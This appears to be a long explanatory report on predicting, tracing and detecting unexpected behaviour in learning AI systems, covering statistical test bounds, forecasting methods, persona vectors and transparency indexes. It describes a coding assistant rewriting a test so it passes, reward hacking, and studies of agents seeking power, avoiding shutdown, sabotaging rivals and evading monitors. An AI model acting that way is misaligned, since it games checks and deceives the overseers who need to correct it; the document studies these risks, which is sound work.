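# Unexpected behaviour in autonomous systems that learn: predicting it, tracing it to original or learned abilities, and detecting it

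## What a learning autonomous system is and where its behaviour comes from

A learning autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions without step-by-step human instruction and has learned at least some of its behaviour from data or experience. Examples include driverless cars and some robots, aircraft controllers, medical programs and programs that set prices. Language-model agents are a newer kind, in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) works through a task by using other software for actions such as searching files, running commands and sending messages.

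Such systems can behave in ways that nobody responsible for them foresaw. Up to three parties may share that responsibility: the developer, who builds and trains the system; the owner, who is answerable for it; and the operator, who runs it day to day. If the system keeps changing after release, they may all be unable to tell whether an odd behaviour was there from the start or came from use. This matters because a fault that was there from the start is probably in every copy, whereas one picked up at a single site may exist only there.

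### Autonomy and learning

Engineers were grading machines by their autonomy well before language models. *Autonomous Systems*, a 2009 Royal Academy of Engineering report on a roundtable discussion, describes four grades. People have full or partial control of a controlled system, such as an ordinary car. A supervised system, such as a programmed lathe, follows an operator's instructions. An automatic system, such as a lift, carries out fixed functions without an operator. Autonomous systems, the highest grade, adapt, learn and "make 'decisions'". The report describes the grades as parts of a continuum, with no fixed lines between them.

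The Academy's definition of autonomy thus includes learning, by which it meant learning that continues during use. One of its examples is a surgical robot that has learnt from past operations and whose failures nobody could attribute to any one person. Many of today's autonomous systems, however, stopped learning before release. A system's degree of autonomy is therefore separate from whether it is locked or adaptive. A locked system changes only when its developer issues a new version, while an adaptive system changes during use.

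The roboticist Winfield argued in *Autonomous Systems and Safety* that learning invalidates a machine's safety certification, because certification assumes that the machine never changes. A reader replied that developers can freeze a system after it has learned, test and release that version, and save data from its use for the next round of learning. Winfield agreed that this solves the problem of learning, but said it doesn't explain why a neural network makes the decisions it does.

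### Training instead of programming

A programmer who writes a lift controller decides what the lift does at each floor, and a colleague can read the rule afterwards. For a system that learns, programmers write a learning procedure and a score, and during training the procedure sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what the system does. Each connection between two units of a neural network has a weight, which fixes how strongly the first unit influences the second. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network does something useful.

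Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write learning from observation as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is an example from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The network receives one part of it, $x_{\text{in}}$, and has to produce another, $x_{\text{tar}}$. For example, $x_{\text{in}}$ could be the opening of a sentence and $x_{\text{tar}}$ its next word. $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. People choose the data, the task and the penalty, but not $\theta^*$, which is whatever set of weights makes the average penalty smallest.

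Reinforcement learning scores actions instead of comparing answers with a target:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is how the system chooses an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$. The reward $r$ is the score for that action, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later scores count for less. Training changes the policy to raise $J$, which makes high-scoring actions more likely. The formula has no term for what the designers meant the score to measure. If a trick earns points, training makes the system more likely to use it. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

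Developers of language models usually combine these methods. They pretrain the model on a very large general collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data closer to its intended use. They also use reinforcement learning from people's ratings to make its responses more acceptable. All of this normally happens before release. As Transformer points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. However, customers who operate a model can sometimes do a little training themselves, which makes them developers to a small extent. For example, Google lets users of its Vertex AI platform train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of a Gemini model whose own weights stay fixed.

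A trained model's weights are numbers such as -0.180 and 0.191. Even a specialist would struggle to work out from them what the model was for, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

### The layers behind one coding assistant

A behaviour can come from more than the model's weights. For example, Claude Code is a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, and it rewrites the test that exposes the bug so that the test passes, that behaviour could come from any of six layers.

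| Layer | In Claude Code | Who can change it | Who can see a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | The program around the model | Anthropic | Anthropic in detail; users see a new program version |
| Trained weights | The Claude model | Anthropic | Anthropic; users see at most a new model name |
| Instructions and settings | Instruction files, settings files | User, team, administrators | People with access to those files |
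| Memory and stored skills | Notes by the assistant, skill files | The assistant and the user | People with access to the user's files |
| Tools and permissions | Commands, outside services, approval rules | User, administrators | People with access to the settings |
| Weight updates in use | None | Nobody | In products that have them, whoever runs the training |

The ordinary code is part of the scaffold, which some researchers call the harness. The scaffold is the software around a model, together with its instructions, tools, permissions and memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, such code takes a snapshot of the user's files before each edit so that the user can restore them. A programming error in this code could have hidden half of the faulty file from the model, leaving it little to work on except the test.

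The test-rewriting could instead come from the weights. Reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests could have made it likely long before this user installed anything. The user would have trouble finding out. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Claude's weights stay fixed while people use it, but outsiders learn little about how often companies update their models. Even the developer may have inherited much of its model from another company. Cursor, which makes a competing assistant, built its Composer 2.5 model by further training weights from another firm, Moonshot.

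Instructions are far easier to inspect. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instruction files, which the user writes, from "auto memory", which consists of notes that Claude writes itself based on corrections and preferences. A line in the instruction file such as "all tests must pass" might explain the rewritten test. The user can list the files that a session has loaded, and a team can keep shared files in a version-control system that records who changed what. However, the document also describes a command that has Claude draft the instruction file, and the user may never revise that draft, so the instructions aren't always the user's own.

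Two copies of the same release begin to differ through their memory. The independent guide *Auto Memory* lists the assistant's notes as private to the user, unlike the project's instruction file, which the team shares. If the programmer once told the assistant to update an outdated test, a note of this could lead it to change a correct one the next month, while a colleague with identical software but without that note would not see this behaviour. Reading the record takes no special skill, because Anthropic keeps transcripts and history unencrypted on the user's machine, protected only by the operating system's file permissions.

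Other agents store skills, which are written procedures that they revise after each task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a repair rule from one type of programming problem may later enter the prompts for a quite different type.

A system's tools and permissions determine how far it can act on a tendency. A set of third-party notes titled *Claude Code* lists several permission modes for the assistant's helper agents, including one for accepting edits and one for bypassing permissions. Under a looser mode, the assistant may carry out actions it could previously only propose, even though its weights and memory have not changed.

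The last layer is weight updates during use, which Claude Code does not have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates it with an imaginary assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. The initiative stresses that this differs from memory. Someone who finds a harmful document in a system's memory can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

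### Original, latent and acquired capabilities

To call a behaviour original or acquired, one has to say compared with what. The reference version is the recorded state of a system, its weights, scaffold and memory, usually as the developer tested and released it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, provide a compact notation. They write an agent as $\pi_{\theta,c}$, with weights $\theta$ and harness $c$, in which they include memory. In the agents they study, the weights stay frozen and the harness changes after each task:

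$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t, \mathcal{H}_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the experience up to that point, and $f$ is the procedure that turns experience into new prompts, notes or code. The reference version is the pair $(\theta, c_0)$. The weights of such an agent are locked but everything else is adaptive, so a supplier who calls the model "frozen" has described only part of the product.

A capability is something a system can do under some conditions, while its behaviour is what it does in a particular situation. A capability is original if the reference version already had it, and latent if it is original but does not show up in ordinary use or testing. People bring out latent capabilities with better prompts, repeated attempts, tools or light training, a process researchers call elicitation. A capability is acquired if the reference version lacked it and later learning produced it.

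Whether a model's weights have changed is not a reliable sign of whether it has gained a new capability. An experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that a change in the weights can improve performance without adding one. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, access to the weights of a very small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra altered 131,072 of them, about 0.016 per cent, and the small model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. ITHome's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that the small model had been getting stuck in loops, and 85 of its first 96 trial answers ran on to the length limit. The edit weakened the signal behind the looping. When the researchers tried the same on another small model that rarely looped, its score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. They concluded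 that such edits remove obstacles to using abilities a model already has and do not necessarily create new ones. Most of the first model's gain therefore probably came from abilities it already had.

In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory received verdicts and corrections after its attempts. It went on to solve 22 of 84 tasks that it had not solved before. Not all 22 successes necessarily reflect acquired abilities, because the agent might have solved a few of these tasks at the start with a better prompt or more attempts. An ability can safely be called acquired where a correction supplied a fact that neither the weights nor the original files contained.

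Behaviour can also change through an environment shift, in which the system stays the same but the situations it meets change. Dupoux and colleagues warn that data unlike the training data can have unpredictable consequences for a deployed system, even one that has learnt nothing since release. Behaviour drift is a change over time in what a system does in the same situation. Someone reading customer complaints may be unable to tell drift from shift.

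Researchers can separate drift from environment shift by testing the agent on the same type of task throughout. Chen and colleagues did this with tasks that they kept out of the agent's learning. They first gave the agent requests with missing details, where it had to ask the user for clarification, then complete requests, where needless questions lowered its score. This change of requests was an environment shift. With one method, which rewrites part of the agent's standing instructions, success on held-out tasks of the first type rose 15.5 percentage points from a starting level of 53.8 per cent. It fell by 13 points after the agent had gone on to learn from the complete requests. The test tasks were still of the first type, so that loss was drift.

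### What is usual in late 2026

Most large models still have fixed weights and are updated through new versions, such as OpenAI's recent Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196* mentioned in November 2026. Developers have a technical reason for this, since it is hard to teach a network new things without erasing old ones, and also a commercial one. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's architect Gabe Goodhart argues that customers trust static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, while a continuously learning model could treat different users differently.

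Dupoux and colleagues go further and write that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment. That is a fair description of the models' weights, but it is misleading about products, because today's agents accumulate knowledge mainly through notes and skill files, according to Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). Engram's post promotes training agents to use such notes, so it has an interest in the claim, but other sources also describe products that learn after deployment. Meta says its Muse Wonder models have "active memory" that carries over from one conversation to the next, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups whose core business involves some form of learning from use. It predicts that memory and revised instructions will spread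 well before routine weight updates, because they are easy to inspect and reverse.

A few products retrain on live use, including Cursor's Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes new versions as often as every five hours. At that pace, a locked system with frequent releases differs little from an adaptive one. The company still tests each version before release, but a customer who wants to name the reference version would have to record the hour as well as the date.

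Models that alter their own weights are still confined to the laboratory. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and a workspace in which they had disabled ordinary training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. After the edit, fewer answers were cut off by the length limit, much as in the MIT experiment, so part of this gain too may have come from ability the model already had. Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that ruined their performance. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and noted that every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

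## How far behaviour can be predicted: proofs, statistics and forecasting trials

People were already arguing in 1960 about whether a learning machine can surprise its builders. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that it can, and that this makes it dangerous. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied four months later in the same journal, *Science*, that a machine only carries out human intentions.

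### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's main example was checkers programs like Samuel's. These programs give numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, and play the move with the highest total. Between games, a learning version goes through the record and calculates which weights would have fitted best with the games won. According to Wiener, 10 to 20 hours of this were enough for the machine to beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and the resulting tactics could be quite new to him.

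Wiener was also worried about speed. He accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they make, but warned that this can happen too late, because a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

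Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the core of Samuel's reply, which was that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades later, when he drafted comments on Wiener's work and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

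Samuel's and Wiener's arguments are compatible because they answer different questions. Samuel's argument concerns where a machine's aims come from. It establishes that the machine has no extra will inside it and that every odd behaviour has a cause in the code, the data or the inputs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to trace a behaviour afterwards. But the programmer can't always foresee the behaviour, as learning checkers programs show. Wiener's argument establishes that someone can know the learning rule completely and still not know the moves. It doesn't establish that the machine has purposes of its own. His bottle factory is a case of a human choosing a bad goal, which is close to what Samuel meant by man's failings.

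Samuel's principle is even less useful for forecasting today, because what developers "put in" to a large language model includes a vast amount of text that none of them has read.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect. But more calculation can't always remove the surprise. Turing had already proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

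Rice's theorem extends the result to any yes-or-no question about what programs do, rather than how their code is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. Examples include whether a program will ever print a password and whether it will ever harm someone.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. The proof is short:

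1. Suppose there were a perfect checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, which always finishes and correctly reports whether program $R$ with input $D$ will harm humans.
2. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$, and build a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then carries out some harmful action.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if $T$ stops. Therefore

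$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

4. The checker would thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

Containment here means blocking the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. No program can provide this, because it would have to determine whether the machine would do harm, and no program can do that correctly in every case.

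The proof is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a single test that works for all programs, but does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that engineers use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has a required property) for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains.

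One of their illustrations has since become a good example of the difference. A "busy beaver" is, roughly, the program of a given size that writes the most before it stops. When they wrote, the five-state case was unsolved. The best known candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians believed about 40 programs would never stop but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined whether each remaining five-state program stops and proved that the candidate was the five-state busy beaver. There is still no general method that can identify the busy beaver for every size.

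A second gap in the argument is that it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. The theorem no longer applies if the strategy may block whatever it cannot prove safe, though such a strategy will also block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think this restriction is too severe for a superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics and poverty need programs without such limits. For a coding assistant, the restriction is usually acceptable. Its owner can forbid it to delete anything outside one folder, whatever the model outputs. Enforcing such a limit at run time requires a proof only about the small program that does the blocking.

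For today's neural networks, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. To produce one word, a language model performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and stops, so anyone with the weights can find out what it does with a given input by running it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, which is too many to test. No one has a formal definition of harm either, or a model of the world good enough to calculate an action's consequences in advance. Proofs about learned systems are therefore most useful for narrow properties, such as a controller's commands staying within set limits for a given range of sensor readings. Even these proofs apply only as long as the sensors and hardware work as assumed.

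### What a clean test record shows

Where proof is out of reach, developers test. Suppose a system goes through $n$ independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

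A system that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use it a million times a day, that is up to 1,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day it allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

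The true rate may of course be far lower than the bound, or even zero. The test record alone cannot tell these cases apart.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking the same question in 3,000 slightly different wordings gives much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is hard when the failure is of an unexpected kind.

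The bound applies to only one version of a system. When a developer changes the weights, or an agent rewrites its own notes, there is a new $p$ to estimate, and the old trials count towards it only if someone can argue that the change made no difference. This problem arises occasionally for a locked system but continually for an adaptive one. A product updated as often as Cursor's Composer would need to repeat its 3,000 clean trials several times a day.

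An environment shift has the same effect. Suppose 1% of uses are of a kind that the tests did not include. Nothing is known about the failure rate there, so it could be anything up to 100%, and the bound on the overall rate becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.011$$

A million uses could now bring about 11,000 failures rather than 1,000, nearly all of them from the 1%.

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that autonomous systems are certain to meet new situations their developers did not prepare for. After a system's release, people will invent things it has to deal with, customers will take it to places its developers don't know, and attackers will look for conditions nobody prepared for. Developers also leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and no testing tool can go through every combination of the events they did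 consider. The paper concludes that engineers should build in general reactions, such as slowing down when the system cannot interpret what is happening. This seems sensible, although slowing down is safe for a delivery robot in a factory yard but not always for a car on a motorway.

### From a small test to a large deployment

The 3/n bound uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also use the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A query can therefore pass a test and still have an elicitation probability above zero. The highest elicitation probabilities among the tested queries give some information about queries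 nobody has tried yet.

The method works as follows. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It is roughly what one should expect from the worst query in a deployment of $n$ queries. The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, gives reason to expect that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

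$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

Here $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that corresponds to $Q_p(n)$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and then extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in rarity reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the straight line implies the same factor for each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The method therefore forecasts a high risk in a large deployment, even though the test produced no harmful answers.

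Jones and colleagues tried this on two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 of them and predicted the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

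The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been badly wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low in 72% of cases, against 34% for the new method. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence.

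They also predicted how common bad queries would be when the test contained none. Their predictions were typically off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic trial, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time in three out of four cases.

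A further trial tested forecasts of an agent's own choices rather than misuse. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of standing instructions that give a model different jobs and personalities. They then gave the same model these instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the likelier one, the average error rose to 0.14, only a little better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does with real tools.

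These trials cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, since checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries. They also draw the test and deployment queries from the same source. The method therefore helps with the small size of a clean test record, but not with the possibility that deployment queries will differ from test queries. If users change what they ask, or attackers adapt to the model, the forecast no longer holds, and neither does the 3/n bound. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with recent queries, which would at least shorten the period each forecast has to cover.

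### Predicting results on tasks nobody has tried

To predict how a system will perform on new tasks, one needs to know what makes a task hard for it. An average score is little help. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition test, but a user can't tell from this score whether the model will solve the next problem, even an obviously easy one.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks and systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover a question's length and how unusual it is, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so there is always room to rate better models. A language model used written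 guides to what each level means to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, for a total of 289,944 ratings. The researchers compared a selection of these with human judgements.

They then ran 15 language models on the questions and worked out each model's level on each scale. In the simplest case, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would be expected to fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. They got better predictions by training a small separate program, an assessor, to estimate the chance of success from a question's ratings. It was more accurate than assessors that work from the question's raw text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and whole benchmarks it had not seen in training.

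Neither the 3/n bound nor the method of Jones and colleagues helps here, so this is real progress. An owner could rate the tasks in a new department before sending an agent there. But the forecast covers only whether the system succeeds on test questions, not what it does when it fails. An agent that gives up gets the same score of zero as one that deletes the file. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for a system's tendencies, such as those that affect safety.

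Because a language model produces the ratings, they may also reflect blind spots that it shares with the models under test. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small but informative samples of benchmark questions, and it also gets its ratings from a language model, GPT-4o.

### Predicting what training will do

All the forecasts so far treat the system as fixed. For a system that learns, we would also like to predict how a given batch of experience will change it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried to do this in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper on character traits in language models.

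While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers described a trait, such as sycophancy, and had a language model write some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. They recorded the activations under both sets and subtracted the average under the discouraging instructions from the average under the encouraging ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations, the persona vector $\hat v$. The further the activations lie in this direction, the more of the trait the model tends to show.

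To predict the effect of a set of training data, they compared the answers in the data, $y_i$, with the answers that the untrained model would itself give to the same prompts, $y_i'$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big]\cdot \hat v$$

Here $a(x_i, y)$ is the average activation for prompt $x_i$ and answer $y$, and $N$ is the number of examples. If $\Delta P$ is large, the data differ from the model's current behaviour in the direction of the trait, and training on them should push the model that way. This prediction can be made without training the model on the data.

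They tested this with three traits (malice, sycophancy and making things up) on two small open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Some training sets displayed a trait openly. Others contained only narrow flaws, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, because narrow training can have broad effects. How far a model shifted along a persona vector during training correlated strongly with how much of the trait it showed afterwards, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The projection difference $\Delta P$, which is available before training, also predicted the later trait scores well. It could also be used to find individual harmful training examples that a language model used as a filter did not flag.

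Of the forecasting trials, this one is the most relevant to the question of original and acquired behaviour, because it connects a later change to particular data. The method requires someone to name the trait in advance, so a tendency that nobody thought of has no vector and produces no warning. It also requires the training data and access to the model's internal activations, which a developer has but a customer of a closed model usually doesn't. The trial covered only three traits in small models, which is a narrow basis for predictions about the far larger models in today's agents.

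### Predicting loss of control

There is no record of the most serious failures to extrapolate from, and once a system has escaped its operators' control, it is too late to use that failure as data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to predict staged versions of such failures from tests of their components that are easier to run, in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026).

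The framework borrows from criminology, where some theories explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. Its three factors are misaligned motive (such as power-seeking and self-preservation), harm-enabling capability (such as skill in cyberattacks) and monitoring evasion (such as deception and hiding abilities in tests). They divide into 13 aspects, which the researchers measured with 29 sets of test tasks. The loss-of-control score is the product of the three factor scores:

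$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

Multiplying the three factors reflects the assumption that all of them must be present together. A very capable system with no bad motives should therefore score near zero, whereas adding the factors would give it a middling score.

The researchers then tested 13 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 20 long simulated scenarios with 20 variants each, or 400 test cases per model. Agents could sabotage a competing program in one group of scenarios and pursue a hidden aim while appearing obedient in another. A run counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and an older model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when it reviewed the record of the run.

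Across the 13 models, the score correlated with the average failure rate at 0.84. Across individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. The score therefore predicts fairly well which models are riskier, but much less accurately which scenarios a particular model will fail in.

Even the first figure is less certain than it looks. With 13 data points, the standard formula gives a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are hardly independent. The 20 variants of a scenario differ only in surface details and should not count as 20 separate trials. In at least one scenario, the agent's standing instructions included keeping a secret copy of some malicious code. A failure there partly measures obedience to a bad instruction, which is useful to know but differs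 from a system misbehaving without being instructed to.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed considerably more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. They also compared versions of several Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the models more capable but also raised their scores for misaligned motives, which an owner who looks only at capability tests would miss.

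The predictions concern the same 13 models, in simulations the researchers designed around the same 13 aspects. No one has yet tested whether a score measured before release predicts trouble in actual use. Such a test would have to keep each system's version unchanged, because Huang and colleagues also found that further training aimed at a model's weak points lowers its failure rate. A forecast made before that training no longer describes the model.

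## What owners and operators know: disclosure audits, surveys and user experiments

Many owners can't tell whether a forecast describes the version they are running, because they know little about what their system consists of, how its developer trained it or when it last changed. There are six separate reasons for this:

- The developer keeps its data and training methods secret.
- The product combines parts from several suppliers, none of which knows the whole.
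- The central part is a set of learned weights, which nobody wrote and nobody can read.
- AI wrote some of the ordinary code, and the people who approved it don't fully understand it.
- The supplier updates the system without saying so, or without saying what changed.
- The user has misread what a setting does.

More disclosure by suppliers could remove much of the ignorance that secrecy, mixed components and unannounced updates cause. It would help less when the ignorance comes from learned weights, or from users thinking they already understand a setting.

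### What developers make public

Many products run on foundation models, large general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the resources behind the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by 9.71 points on average. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

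The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the figures are not comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. Falling participation is better evidence that companies have become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project, shows that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025, although the researchers contacted a somewhat larger group the second time.

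The most important gaps for telling original from acquired behaviour concern versions and tests. All 13 developers publish a log of changes, but at least six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, publish no rules for how they name and retire versions, so their customers may be unable to tell whether the model name in their settings still refers to the same weights. No developer disclosed how far its test questions overlap with its training data. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether a high score at release came from a general ability or from training data that included the answers.

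Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from naming their data sources, and to competition over computing power. But IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so secrecy is largely a business decision. Even if IBM published all its data sources, it might still not know why its model gives a particular answer. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26. An owner who has the weights can at least verify that they haven't changed, which a customer of a closed model cannot do. But the owner can't tell from the weights which data produced a behaviour.

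The index covers the companies' leading models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. It also counts only public information, though a large customer may learn more under contract. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not much else.

### Agents with several suppliers

Owners of agents have a further problem, because the company that sells an agent often didn't build the model inside it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each, including its underlying model, memory, approval rules and safety tests. They used public documents and the products' interfaces, and didn't test the agents' behaviour. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of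 the 240 on safety.

HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses set up agents for office work, and knowledge of the product is divided among the customer, HubSpot and OpenAI. The customer fills in a template with instructions, and Breeze automatically selects an OpenAI model, which the customer can't inspect. The finished agent can then start work by itself, for instance when a database entry changes. HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use their agents. If an agent started entering wrong details in customer records, the cause might lie in the customer's instructions, HubSpot's template or OpenAI's weights, and each company could examine only its own part.

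The two indexes together give a rough picture of what an operator can find out:

| What an operator might want to know | Available for | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| That a new release changed something | 13 of 13 developers | Wan and colleagues |
| How the developer names and retires versions | At most 7 of 13 developers | Wan and colleagues |
| Which earlier models the model derives from | 7 of 13 developers | Wan and colleagues |
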